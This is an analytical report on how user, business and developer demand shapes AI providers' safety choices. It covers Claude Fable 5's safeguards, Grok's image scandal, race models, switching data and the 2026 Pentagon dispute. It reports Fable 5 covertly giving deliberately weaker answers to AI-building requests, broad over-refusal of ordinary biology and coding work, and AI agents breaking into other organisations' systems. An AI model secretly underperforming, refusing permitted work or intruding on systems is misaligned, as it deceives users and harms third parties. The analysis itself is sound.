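Real people shared some of the simulated customers' tastes. Shown pairs of product descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But they never received the products. A customer who buys a phone case described as silicone and finds that it is hard plastic can return it and write a bad review, and El and Zou accept that real users might punish fabricated claims. The experiment is therefore most informative about qualities that people cannot check afterwards, including many that matter for safety.

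### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually broad safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request. If a request seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concedes that the safeguards were stricter than ideal but says they affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

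Even a 5% rate would annoy many people. If each session had an independent 5% chance of triggering the safeguards, 64% of people with 20 sessions would trigger them at least once. In practice, the interruptions mostly affected certain kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench, a software test, and that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model. The safeguards had made it harder for outsiders to inform users about the model.

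The loudest complaints were about a hidden safeguard. When users asked for help building advanced AI models, Fable 5 would give them deliberately weaker answers without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic, Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Researchers found the passage within hours. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for such work while hampering everyone else.

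Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. This is a clear case of users changing a provider's behaviour by complaining, because the safeguard affected so little traffic that lost sales can hardly explain such a quick response. Anthropic became more honest with its users, but warned that they might see more false alarms. People trying to evade a visible safeguard can also see when they need to try something else.

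Reports that Fable 5's refusals drove customers to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, trace back to a post by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel knows his own firm's usage best. SemiAnalysis is a large customer, and in an interview, *The supply and demand of AI tokens*, he put its spending on Claude at a rate of $7 million. The firm could move a lot of work by itself, but his post doesn't show how many other customers switched.

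Other events make the move hard to interpret. Willison (2026) noted that on 12 June, three days after the launch, a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic had to switch it off for everyone. Customers who left that week may just have needed a model they could use. When Fable 5 returned, Reddit users complained that its new safeguards interrupted too many ordinary programming tasks, according to *False Positives*.

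Better spending data come from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses and has billing records from 70,000 of them. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%, with Fable third. Willison suggests that Fable's high price made it less popular. These figures don't show which customers left for OpenAI, whose sales also jumped that month after it launched GPT-5.6. But they suggest that many customers who found Fable 5 too expensive or restrictive could use another Claude model, in which case Anthropic kept their business.

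### Which refusals are needless

Removing a refusal does not reduce safety if the request was harmless and the change does not let dangerous requests through. Fable 5's biology safeguards initially caused many needless refusals. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology questions at launch, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results, so that it could release the model for other uses.

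On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the system. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, because the same knowledge can help someone make a medicine or a weapon. Users' complaints may have hastened the change, but Anthropic had promised at launch to narrow these safeguards, so the complaints were probably not its only reason.

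The 85% reduction does not prove that all those refusals were needless. Suppose users send a million biology requests, 100 of them dangerous. The old classifier blocks 900,000, including all the dangerous ones. The new one blocks 135,000 but misses two of the dangerous ones. Users are pleased that about 765,000 more harmless requests get an answer, and nobody notices the two missed requests unless they lead to serious harm. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally catch dangerous requests, but it does not report how many the classifier misses.

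A provider can reduce refusals by building a more accurate classifier or by making the existing one less cautious. Competition rewards both because users experience the same improvement either way, but making the classifier less cautious takes much less work.

Removing needless refusals can also make it easier to keep the useful ones. In the earlier example, a safe default used up a tenth of each user's value, and a provider with 10% refusal-averse users needed more than 19% of its users to be discerning before that default paid. If better classifiers halved the refusal-averse share, the threshold would fall to 14.5%. User pressure that leads to more accurate refusals is good for safety as well as convenience.

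Even accurate safeguards cannot satisfy everyone, because a drug developer may need the same information as a weapons maker, and the wording of a request may not reveal who sent it. Anthropic responds by giving vetted researchers access to less restricted models. If the vetting works, this protects third parties better than selling a permissive version to anyone who wants one.

### Harm to people who never chose the assistant

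Bengio and colleagues pointed out that many of the harms AI can do fall on third parties. Economists call these harms externalities because they fall on people outside the transaction between buyer and seller. Victims who were never the provider's customers cannot punish it by leaving.

An example with invented figures shows how little a provider may lose when its users harm other people. Suppose an assistant's users make sexual images of 10,000 people without their consent, and each victim would have paid $1,000 to prevent it. The total harm is $10 million. If 2% of the victims subscribe to the assistant at $120 a year and all of them cancel, the provider loses $24,000 a year. Its annual loss would reach $10 million only if about 83,000 other subscribers cancelled in sympathy.

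This happened on a large scale with Grok, the assistant that xAI built into the social network X. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group often critical of X, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

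X first responded by limiting image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. That made misuse easier to trace, but it also gave users a reason to subscribe. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. A few days later, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

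There is no good evidence that Grok's use fell. Apptopia figures reported by news outlets at the time showed Grok downloads rising in early January. Some of the new users may have been curious or investigating the scandal, and downloads do not measure how many existing users left. Zou's survey cannot show a decline either, because it has no comparable figure for Grok from before the scandal.

Even so, the timing suggests that governments had more influence than departing users. People who object strongly to such images had little reason to be paying for Grok, and content policy was a leading attraction for the few Grok users Awan and colleagues surveyed. People who sympathise with strangers harmed by a provider can punish it by leaving only if they are its customers when the harm occurs.

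### The race to build the strongest model first

Providers also compete to build the most capable model first. This race overlaps with the competition for users, because a better model attracts users, whose payments help finance the next one. But a company might race even if it expected no extra subscribers, because it believes that the first to automate AI research will gain a lasting commercial lead.

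Gan (2026) models this second contest on its own in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. Faster research brings the company closer to winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every company's gains. In Gan's model, revenue from customers does not affect the companies' decisions.

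Each of three competing companies considers only a third of the risk it adds, since the other two bear the rest. It also fears losing the prize if it slows down. With Gan's chosen figures, the three companies take 18 months to go from a system that automates programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint gains, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

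These probabilities are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and adjusts the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The direction of the incentives is more informative than the probabilities. At that speed, one more month of delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, yet no company would choose to delay alone. Even the common rule includes only the companies' own losses, not the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

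Because the model leaves out customer revenue, it cannot be used to prove that users have no influence. A company that lost enough business might struggle to buy chips or attract investors. In the short run, though, losing users would free computing power that the company could use for research. Users also reward fast development when they rush to the newest AI model.

Moving to a more cautious provider would not solve the problem either. When one company slows down in Gan's model, its rivals slow down by less. Adding companies makes each one race harder and raises the total risk in the cases Gan calculated. In the models by Collina and her co-authors, an extra provider could help users by offering better advice, but it may also make them less safe if it joins the race.

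## Business customers and developers as buyers of safety

Individual users may prefer an assistant that flatters them, and most cannot tell how carefully its maker tested it. A company that buys an assistant for its staff, or builds one into its product, has more to spend, more ways to check what it is buying and more to lose if the assistant misbehaves. Business customers could therefore put more pressure on providers than consumers do, at least over the kinds of safety that affect their business.

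Business customers have far larger accounts than individual users. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which large companies spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models.

Some business customers also have staff who can test a model before buying it. Costa describes how Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built its product entirely on OpenAI's models and then compared them with others on legal tasks. Seven models beat its original system, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, and Harvey added Anthropic and Google as suppliers. The same staff could test for invented case law or leaked client files, but they have less reason to test whether a model would help a stranger plan a cyberattack.

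Firms can get written commitments in contracts that consumers have to take on trust. According to Taboga, banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need documented data handling, the ability to audit, and a supplier they can hold liable. Costa adds that each new supplier requires another security review and another agreement on how long it keeps data and whether it trains on them. Most of these terms protect the buyer's own data. Neither Taboga nor Costa mentions buyers who demand a minimum period of safety testing before a model's release.

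Firms can also be held liable for what an assistant tells their customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. A firm with a million customers can face the same complaint many times, while a consumer who gets bad advice bears only his own loss.

Some business spending bypasses these checks, though. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimate in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that 27% of companies' spending on AI applications starts with individual employees adopting a tool, compared with 7% for ordinary software. In a Gartner study cited by Costa, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using public AI tools against the rules.

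### Tsoy's model of a provider and its clients

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety such firms would pay for. In the main model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing client firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in this order:

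1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting more training data.
2. Each client firm bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own version of the assistant.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Accidents cost the client firms money through fines or lost reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider gains from safety only because its clients will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

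A client firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* measures how expensive avoidable accidents are. The firm's own safety investment is *k* and the provider's is *n*. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training data suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own. The exponent β determines how quickly more training reduces accidents.

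Let *A* be how much a firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises, and λ the price of a unit of its own safety training. The firm adds training until the total, *k* + *n*<sup>ρ</sup>, reaches

(β*bA*/λ)<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>.

If the provider has already done that much, the firm adds nothing.

### Why clients invest more than suits their industry

When a travel agency has fewer accidents, its costs fall and it can sell more trips. Some of its new customers come from rival agencies, so its gain is partly its rivals' loss. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

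Tsoy's formulas show how this effect grows with the number of firms. In the table, the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), β is 1, and a safety level of 100 is what each firm would choose if two were competing.

| Competing firms | Safety level each firm chooses | Level that maximises industry profit | Level that maximises profit plus consumers' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
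| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

With ten firms, each chooses twice the level of safety that would maximise industry profit, but a third less than it would with only one rival, because each firm sells less and so has fewer accidents to prevent. The last column leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy shows that including it usually raises the best level of safety when training can prevent most of the harm.

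### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider's safety work helps all its clients, but the provider receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that ten firms use its model, ρ is 0.5, and a unit of safety training costs 1 whoever pays for it. If the provider invests *n*, each client can save √*n* on its own training. The provider and clients together do best when the provider invests 25, which saves each client 5, or 50 in total.

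Now suppose that the provider and each client split the gain equally when they bargain over the fee. If the provider invests 25, it collects 25 in higher fees and makes no profit. If it invests 6.25, it collects 12.5 and keeps 6.25, the most it can earn. It therefore invests a quarter of the amount that would be best for the supply chain as a whole.

The clients would gain by paying the provider to invest more. But each bargains separately after the provider has spent the money, so the provider cannot use the expense to demand a higher fee. In the model, charging by the token reduces investment further, because it raises the cost of every use and leaves less to share. Under the same assumptions, the provider's best investment falls from 6.25 to about 4.1.

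In this example, the travel agencies' customers lose nothing in safety, since each agency makes up the difference itself, but ten firms repeat work that the provider could have done once. People who use the provider's own assistant, whom Tsoy does not model, have no agency to make up the difference. If the provider invests so much that clients add nothing, it alone determines how safe the product is. It may then invest too little or too much for the industry, depending on its share of the gains and how strongly its clients compete.

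### What changes with several providers

Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers, where a client that can threaten to move to a rival negotiates a lower fee, but each provider invests the same amount in safety. In this sketch, the threat changes how the two sides divide the total value of the deal, but the provider still gets the same share of the gain from each extra unit of safety.

This conclusion depends on the sketch's assumption that firms choose their providers before anyone invests in safety. If large buyers compared models' safety before choosing, a provider could win clients by investing more. The sketch also requires some switching costs, because without them competition would drive fees too low for providers to recover any safety investment.

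Making providers liable also has mixed effects. If a law shifts part of clients' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and nobody invests more in safety. Additional liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost may shrink the business and leave less to invest.

Tsoy's analysis covers only ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophes. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, so no client is put off by refusals. It counts accidents only when they cost a client money. A firm that uses an assistant to write advertisements has little reason to pay for safeguards against bioweapons, because a terrorist's use of the same model would not cost the firm money.

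### New providers with less to lose

A new company may not need as safe a model to enter the market as an established one needs to stay in it. *Safety versus Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) studies an established provider that risks damage to its reputation unless its model is safe enough, and a newcomer that can avoid such damage more easily. Because the newcomer can concentrate on performance, it may be able to enter the market with much less training data than its rival has.

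Suppose an established provider could build a model that scores 90 for usefulness (the numbers here are invented), but the safeguards it needs to protect its reputation reduce the score to 84. A newcomer with less data could reach 86 at best, and its lighter safeguards reduce that to 85. Customers who compare only usefulness will choose the newcomer, so average safety falls even though competition has increased.

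The new provider's advantage should shrink as the provider becomes well known. Client firms could also offset it, since a travel agency suffers from its chatbot's mistakes whoever supplied the model. But a client that is a startup with little reputation of its own may be as willing to take risks as the new provider. Tsoy notes that the paper by Jagadeesan and her co-authors is about barriers to entry, not how much established providers invest in safety.

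### How often firms change provider

The most widely cited figures on switching come from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. In June and July 2025, it surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and startups that build AI applications. Over the previous year, 11% had switched provider, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. Costa mistakenly credits these figures to Menlo's larger survey from later that year. With 150 respondents, the true share of switchers could easily be anywhere from 6% to 16%.

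Firms moved quickly to newer models from the same provider. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users in the survey had adopted Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. Menlo concludes that firms can switch providers fairly easily but rarely do, and that performance drives their choice. A provider that keeps improving its models can apparently retain most of its business customers.

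Tully and colleagues estimated in Menlo's later survey of 495 US decision-makers that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% between 2023 and 2025, while Google's rose from 7% to 21%.

Shares can change this much without many firms leaving a supplier, because the market was growing and firms were adding suppliers. Menlo's estimate of spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $12.5 billion for 2025. OpenAI had a 34% share in 2024, according to the Menlo report quoted by Willison (2024). By these rough figures, OpenAI's income from such customers nearly tripled, from about $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion, even though its share fell.

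The survey that Costa cites found that 81% of large companies were using or testing at least three families of models in January 2026, up from 68% in the middle of 2025. JPMorgan, for instance, designed its internal AI system for more than 200,000 employees so that the bank could change models. Being able to switch makes its threat to leave a provider more believable, but if it sends each task to the model that does it best, no provider loses the account for being less safe.

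Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) got a very different ranking. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that OpenAI receives about 56% of spending and that 78% of companies use its models in production, compared with 44% for Anthropic. The firm surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and invests in OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Menlo estimated spending from companies' use of models in their own software, so the two surveys measure somewhat different things, but each ranks first a company in which its publisher has invested. Both found that Anthropic gained ground, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

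### Developers on OpenRouter

Records of which models developers use avoid some of the problems of surveys. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, so trying another model takes very little work. If safety influenced developers' choices, the effect should be easier to see here than among firms with long contracts.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. Developers adopted new models quickly, and use settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but there was no obvious drop in use of rival models. Two Gemini releases seemed to attract new use without reducing use of other models. Four popular applications, two for coding and two for chatting with fictional characters, each used several models at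 once.

Developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4% against 72.9%). Fradkin suggests that they may have preferred its style, trusted the brand or used tools that worked especially well with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also new and initially had usage limits. Fradkin also lists speed, reliability and licence terms among the differences between models, but not safety. Because Fradkin did not compare the models on safety, the data cannot show whether it mattered to developers.

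OpenRouter was also a small part of the market. Its customers spent just over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $75 million a year. That was less than 1% of the $8.4 billion a year that Menlo estimated for total spending on access to models that summer. Coding and role-play applications accounted for much of OpenRouter's use, and banks and hospitals may choose quite differently.

By 2026, developers had moved heavily toward other suppliers. Taboga compares weekly use of closed models, which run only on servers that their providers control or approve, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with total use:

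| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four US companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, while use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold. Many of these others are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A study cited by Taboga found that open models on OpenRouter cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens in 2025, compared with $1.86 for closed ones. If the same prices had applied in July 2026 and all the other models had been open, the four companies would still have received about 71% of the spending, a far smaller loss of revenue than their share of tokens suggests.

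The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to save several million dollars. A closed provider that raises prices to cover an expensive safeguard gives other firms a reason to switch to cheaper models too.

### Leaving for a model that nobody controls

Once a firm downloads an open-weight model, the developer cannot withdraw that copy, tighten its safeguards or see what anyone does with it. Users can also retrain the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. When a hosting company runs the model, as on OpenRouter, that company can still add filters or cut off a customer, but no provider controls the default safeguards on a copy that someone runs on their own computers.

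Open-weight models benefit some careful buyers. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, test one version thoroughly and know that it will not change suddenly. But it must also supply whatever safeguards the developer left out. Tsoy finds that firms using an open-weight model generally have less safety overall, because they no longer benefit from a provider's continuing investment.

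Refusal-averse users gain more, since they can leave for an assistant with no enforceable refusals. In the earlier example, where 80% of refusal-averse users could switch, a safe default was profitable if at least 43% of discerning users could switch too. If open-weight models let all refusal-averse users leave, that minimum rises to 47.5%. The people who leave may also become more dangerous to others, because no company can detect or stop their misuse.

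Large companies have been slow to adopt open models. Tully and colleagues put these models at 11% of companies' use in 2025, down from 19% a year earlier. Running them well takes specialised chips and staff, and one respondent told Menlo Ventures that the open models his company had tried could not keep up with closed ones. These findings predate the 2026 surge in open-model use on OpenRouter, so the share may have risen since.

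### Evidence that firms choose on safety

The most direct evidence comes from Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted by Willison. "Security and safety considerations" was the most common reason organisations gave for moving to a new language model, at 46%, ahead of price at 44%, performance at 42% and new capabilities at 41%. These figures are too close for the order to mean much. The answer also combines security, such as keeping company data from leaking, with every other kind of safety, so a firm could choose it without caring whether the assistant helps criminals.

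Perhaps few firms switch providers over security or safety. If 46% of the switchers in Menlo's 2025 survey had security or safety among their reasons, that would be seven or eight of the 150 respondents, or about 5%.

Anthropic's growth fits Menlo's view that performance drives the choice of provider. Tully and colleagues attribute that growth mainly to coding, where they estimate that Claude had 54% of the market and OpenAI 21%. Costa's table of twelve organisations and their AI suppliers lists reasons such as better results on particular tasks and less dependence on one company. No organisation's stated reasons include a provider's safety record, but Costa chose the cases to show why firms use several suppliers, not why they prefer one.

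Large companies' avoidance of Chinese models is better evidence that they will pay for a supplier they trust. These models were cheap and popular with startups in 2025, yet Tully and colleagues found that they made up only 1% of large companies' use. Taboga points to Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence, and to a case where an earlier version of the Kimi model disclosed a user's résumé to a stranger. Buyers were evidently willing to give up large savings, though weaker performance and political pressure may also have put them off. The risks Taboga describes would fall on the buyers themselves, through leaked data or legal trouble.

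## What users did after the Pentagon contract and after the agent break-ins

Twice in 2026, users had a reason to leave a provider over its conduct, even though its assistant worked as well as before. In February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, and OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon. From July, both companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Millions of people downloaded Claude after the Pentagon dispute. The user figures for the months around the break-ins are much less detailed.

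### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) In late January, newspapers began to report a dispute over what the military could do with Claude. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that decide to strike without direct human oversight. On 26 February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused the department's terms.

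The government retaliated the next day, a Friday. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced that it would supply the department's classified network instead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). Sam Altman, who had earlier supported Anthropic's two limits, said OpenAI's contract also contained them.

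The label hurt Anthropic's other business less than the threat had suggested. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the label applied only to customers' use of Claude in their contracts with the department. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label later in March.

### A weekend of uninstalls

On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day and downloads fell 13%, according to figures quoted in Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* Sensor Tower found that US downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. By Monday, Claude was the most downloaded app on all kinds of US phones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

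The 295% figure is hard to interpret without the number of uninstalls on an ordinary day. If 50 million Americans have the ChatGPT app and 0.1% of them delete it on a normal day, a 295% rise means 147,500 extra deletions, or about 0.3% of users. If only 0.02% normally delete it, the same rise means 29,500, or about 0.06% of users. The jump shows that something unusual happened that Saturday, but OpenAI could have had almost as many users on Sunday as on Friday.

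Deleting the ChatGPT app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser. Some people had probably stopped using the app months before the news gave them a reason to delete it.

Claude's percentages have the same weakness, because its downloads started from a low level. Americans downloaded it about 670,000 times in January, or roughly 22,000 times a day. OpenAI's announcement also came only at the end of the Friday with the 37% rise, so much of that rise was probably a response to Anthropic's refusal, or to Trump's attack on the company, rather than to anything OpenAI had done.

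### How many people joined the boycott

QuitGPT, the campaign to leave ChatGPT, began before the Pentagon contract. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. The organisers later added military use to their complaints. They want OpenAI's executives to stop such donations and the company to bar the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

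The campaign claimed more than 1.5 million participants on 2 March (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*) and 2.5 million within days. Its organisers claimed 4.5 million by the time they gave an interview to Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information (*Raving Against the Machine*). Psst.org did not verify the figures.

These totals include more than the people who left ChatGPT. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the 2.5 million included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. The later total partly counts social media shares (Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*), so one person could be counted several times without ever having had an account. The organisers also say that uninstalls rose by almost 600%, about twice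 the figure Alberto quotes.

Their more useful claim is that they directly caused over 200,000 people to cancel subscriptions. If that is right and each paid $20 a month, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year. That would be 0.16% of its 2026 revenue target, which Alberto puts at about $30 billion. He also considers a far worse case, in which ten million users leave and 5% of them were paying. OpenAI would then lose about $10 million a month, or 0.4% of the target over a year (Alberto gives 0.33%).

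Boycotters can also target larger accounts. One supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract that the organisers say is worth over $1 million a year. Losing it would cost OpenAI as much as losing about 4,200 subscribers.

### From March to September

The surge in interest in Claude partly faded. According to Apptopia figures published by Big Technology, Claude's monthly US downloads rose from about 670,000 in January to 7.42 million in March, then fell to 3.26 million in September, less than half the peak but nearly five times the January figure. Over the same months, Claude's share of daily users grew roughly tenfold, while ChatGPT's fell from 41.8% to 30.7%.

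Little of Claude's growth in March came from people who would otherwise have downloaded another assistant. Its monthly downloads rose by 6.75 million between January and March, while downloads of all AI apps, Claude included, rose by 6.46 million, so downloads of the other apps fell by only about 290,000. Most people who installed Claude already had another assistant or were new to such apps.

Daniel McCarthy, one of the researchers behind the mobile-app study, saw the same pattern in active users. He told the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business that OpenAI's numbers were roughly flat just after the boycott began, while Anthropic's rose sharply. The publicity had drawn new attention to AI assistants in general.

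ChatGPT's falling share is therefore poor evidence that it lost users. Its daily user count would have fallen between January and September only if the whole market had grown by less than 36%. *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026) notes that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users in June. In March it was still gaining paying subscribers rapidly.

ChatGPT's share had also been falling long before people objected to the Pentagon contract. Alberto puts its share of US daily users at 57% in August 2025 and 42% in February 2026, a loss of 2.5 percentage points a month. In Apptopia's figures, it lost about 1.4 points a month from January to September 2026. The two series may not cover the same apps, but comparing them shows no sign that the boycott sped up the decline.

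Most of the share that ChatGPT lost over the year went to Google, which had taken no public stand in the dispute. Similarweb's website traffic figures, reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*, show ChatGPT's share falling from 77.43% to 56.72% in a year and Gemini's rising from 6% to 25.46%. The Decoder attributes Gemini's growth to Google's promotion of it on Android phones. Claude had only 6.02%, but that was nearly three times its share a month earlier.

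### Other reasons to try Claude

Anthropic was advertising heavily at the time. In its Super Bowl commercials in early February, it mocked OpenAI for putting advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that Claude would never have any. Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the commercials ran and stayed in the top ten afterwards, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It had therefore climbed most of the way up the chart before the Pentagon dispute came to a head. The last few places may still have required the most downloads, because the gaps between apps tend to be largest at the top.

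The best evidence about paying customers comes from card payments. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026) reports an analysis of about 28 million US consumers by Indagari, a firm that studies transactions. New subscriptions to Claude rose most sharply between the first reports of the dispute in late January and Amodei's statement on 26 February. OpenAI had not yet announced its contract, so anger at that contract cannot explain the rise. Former subscribers also returned in record numbers in February.

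News of the dispute could explain the rise in subscriptions, but so could the commercials, which ran in the same weeks. Anthropic had also released Cowork, a tool for office work, in January, and its programming tool Claude Code was growing in popularity. Subscriptions rose again in late March, when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer by itself, a feature limited to paying users. People could have subscribed for that feature without knowing about the dispute with the Pentagon.

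App rankings outside the United States help a little to separate these causes. Claude also reached first place on the iPhone in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Switzerland, where far fewer people watch the Super Bowl. This suggests that the news mattered more than the commercials, at least in the last days of February. The new products remain a possible cause, because customers abroad could buy them too.

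The dispute probably caused most of the jump at the end of February, since nothing else on that scale happened the same weekend. How much it contributed to growth over the following six months is unknown. People who came to Claude in protest may have stayed because they liked it, and Anthropic's memory import made the switch easier.

### Whether refusing paid

Anthropic's lost contract was worth up to $200 million, which can be compared with revenue from new subscribers to test roughly whether users can make such a refusal profitable. TechCrunch found estimates of 18 million to 30 million consumer users for Claude. If about 13% of them subscribed, as in the Sensor Tower data, Claude had between 2.3 and 3.9 million paying users in March. Anthropic said that paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year, which means it added at least 1.2 to 2 million subscribers. At $20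 a month, they would bring in roughly $280 million to $470 million a year.

If the dispute accounted for even half of them, they would pay Anthropic about as much in one year as the whole contract was worth. This comparison leaves out the cost of serving them and the customers whom the supply-chain label may have scared off, and the estimates of user numbers are very loose. Still, the refusal may well have met the fourth premise, that keeping or winning discerning users brings in more money than the safer conduct costs.

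Anthropic could not have known this on 26 February. Its whole government business was under threat, and it had no comparable case for predicting how consumers would react. Other companies now have this example, and a provider that expects a similar reward may find it easier to refuse next time. However, the Pentagon had a replacement within hours, so the refusal changed who supplied the military's AI and on what terms, but did not stop the military from getting it.

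### What OpenAI changed in its contract

OpenAI published parts of the contract on 28 February and an amendment on 2 March, three days after announcing the deal. Both appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026):

| Subject | Original text | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No unconstrained monitoring of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
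| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The ban covers it |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not mentioned | Excluded unless there is a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The clause on bought data closed a gap. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first version restricted only "private information", so the department could have analysed location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from data brokers. Anthropic had reportedly asked for a similar guarantee before its own talks failed.

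The new text still depends on what counts as intentional or deliberate surveillance, and legal experts questioned how enforceable it was. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a significant improvement in how it handled surveillance but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The Intercept (2026) was more critical, arguing that OpenAI's muddled messages that week raised further questions about how far the company would go along with the government.

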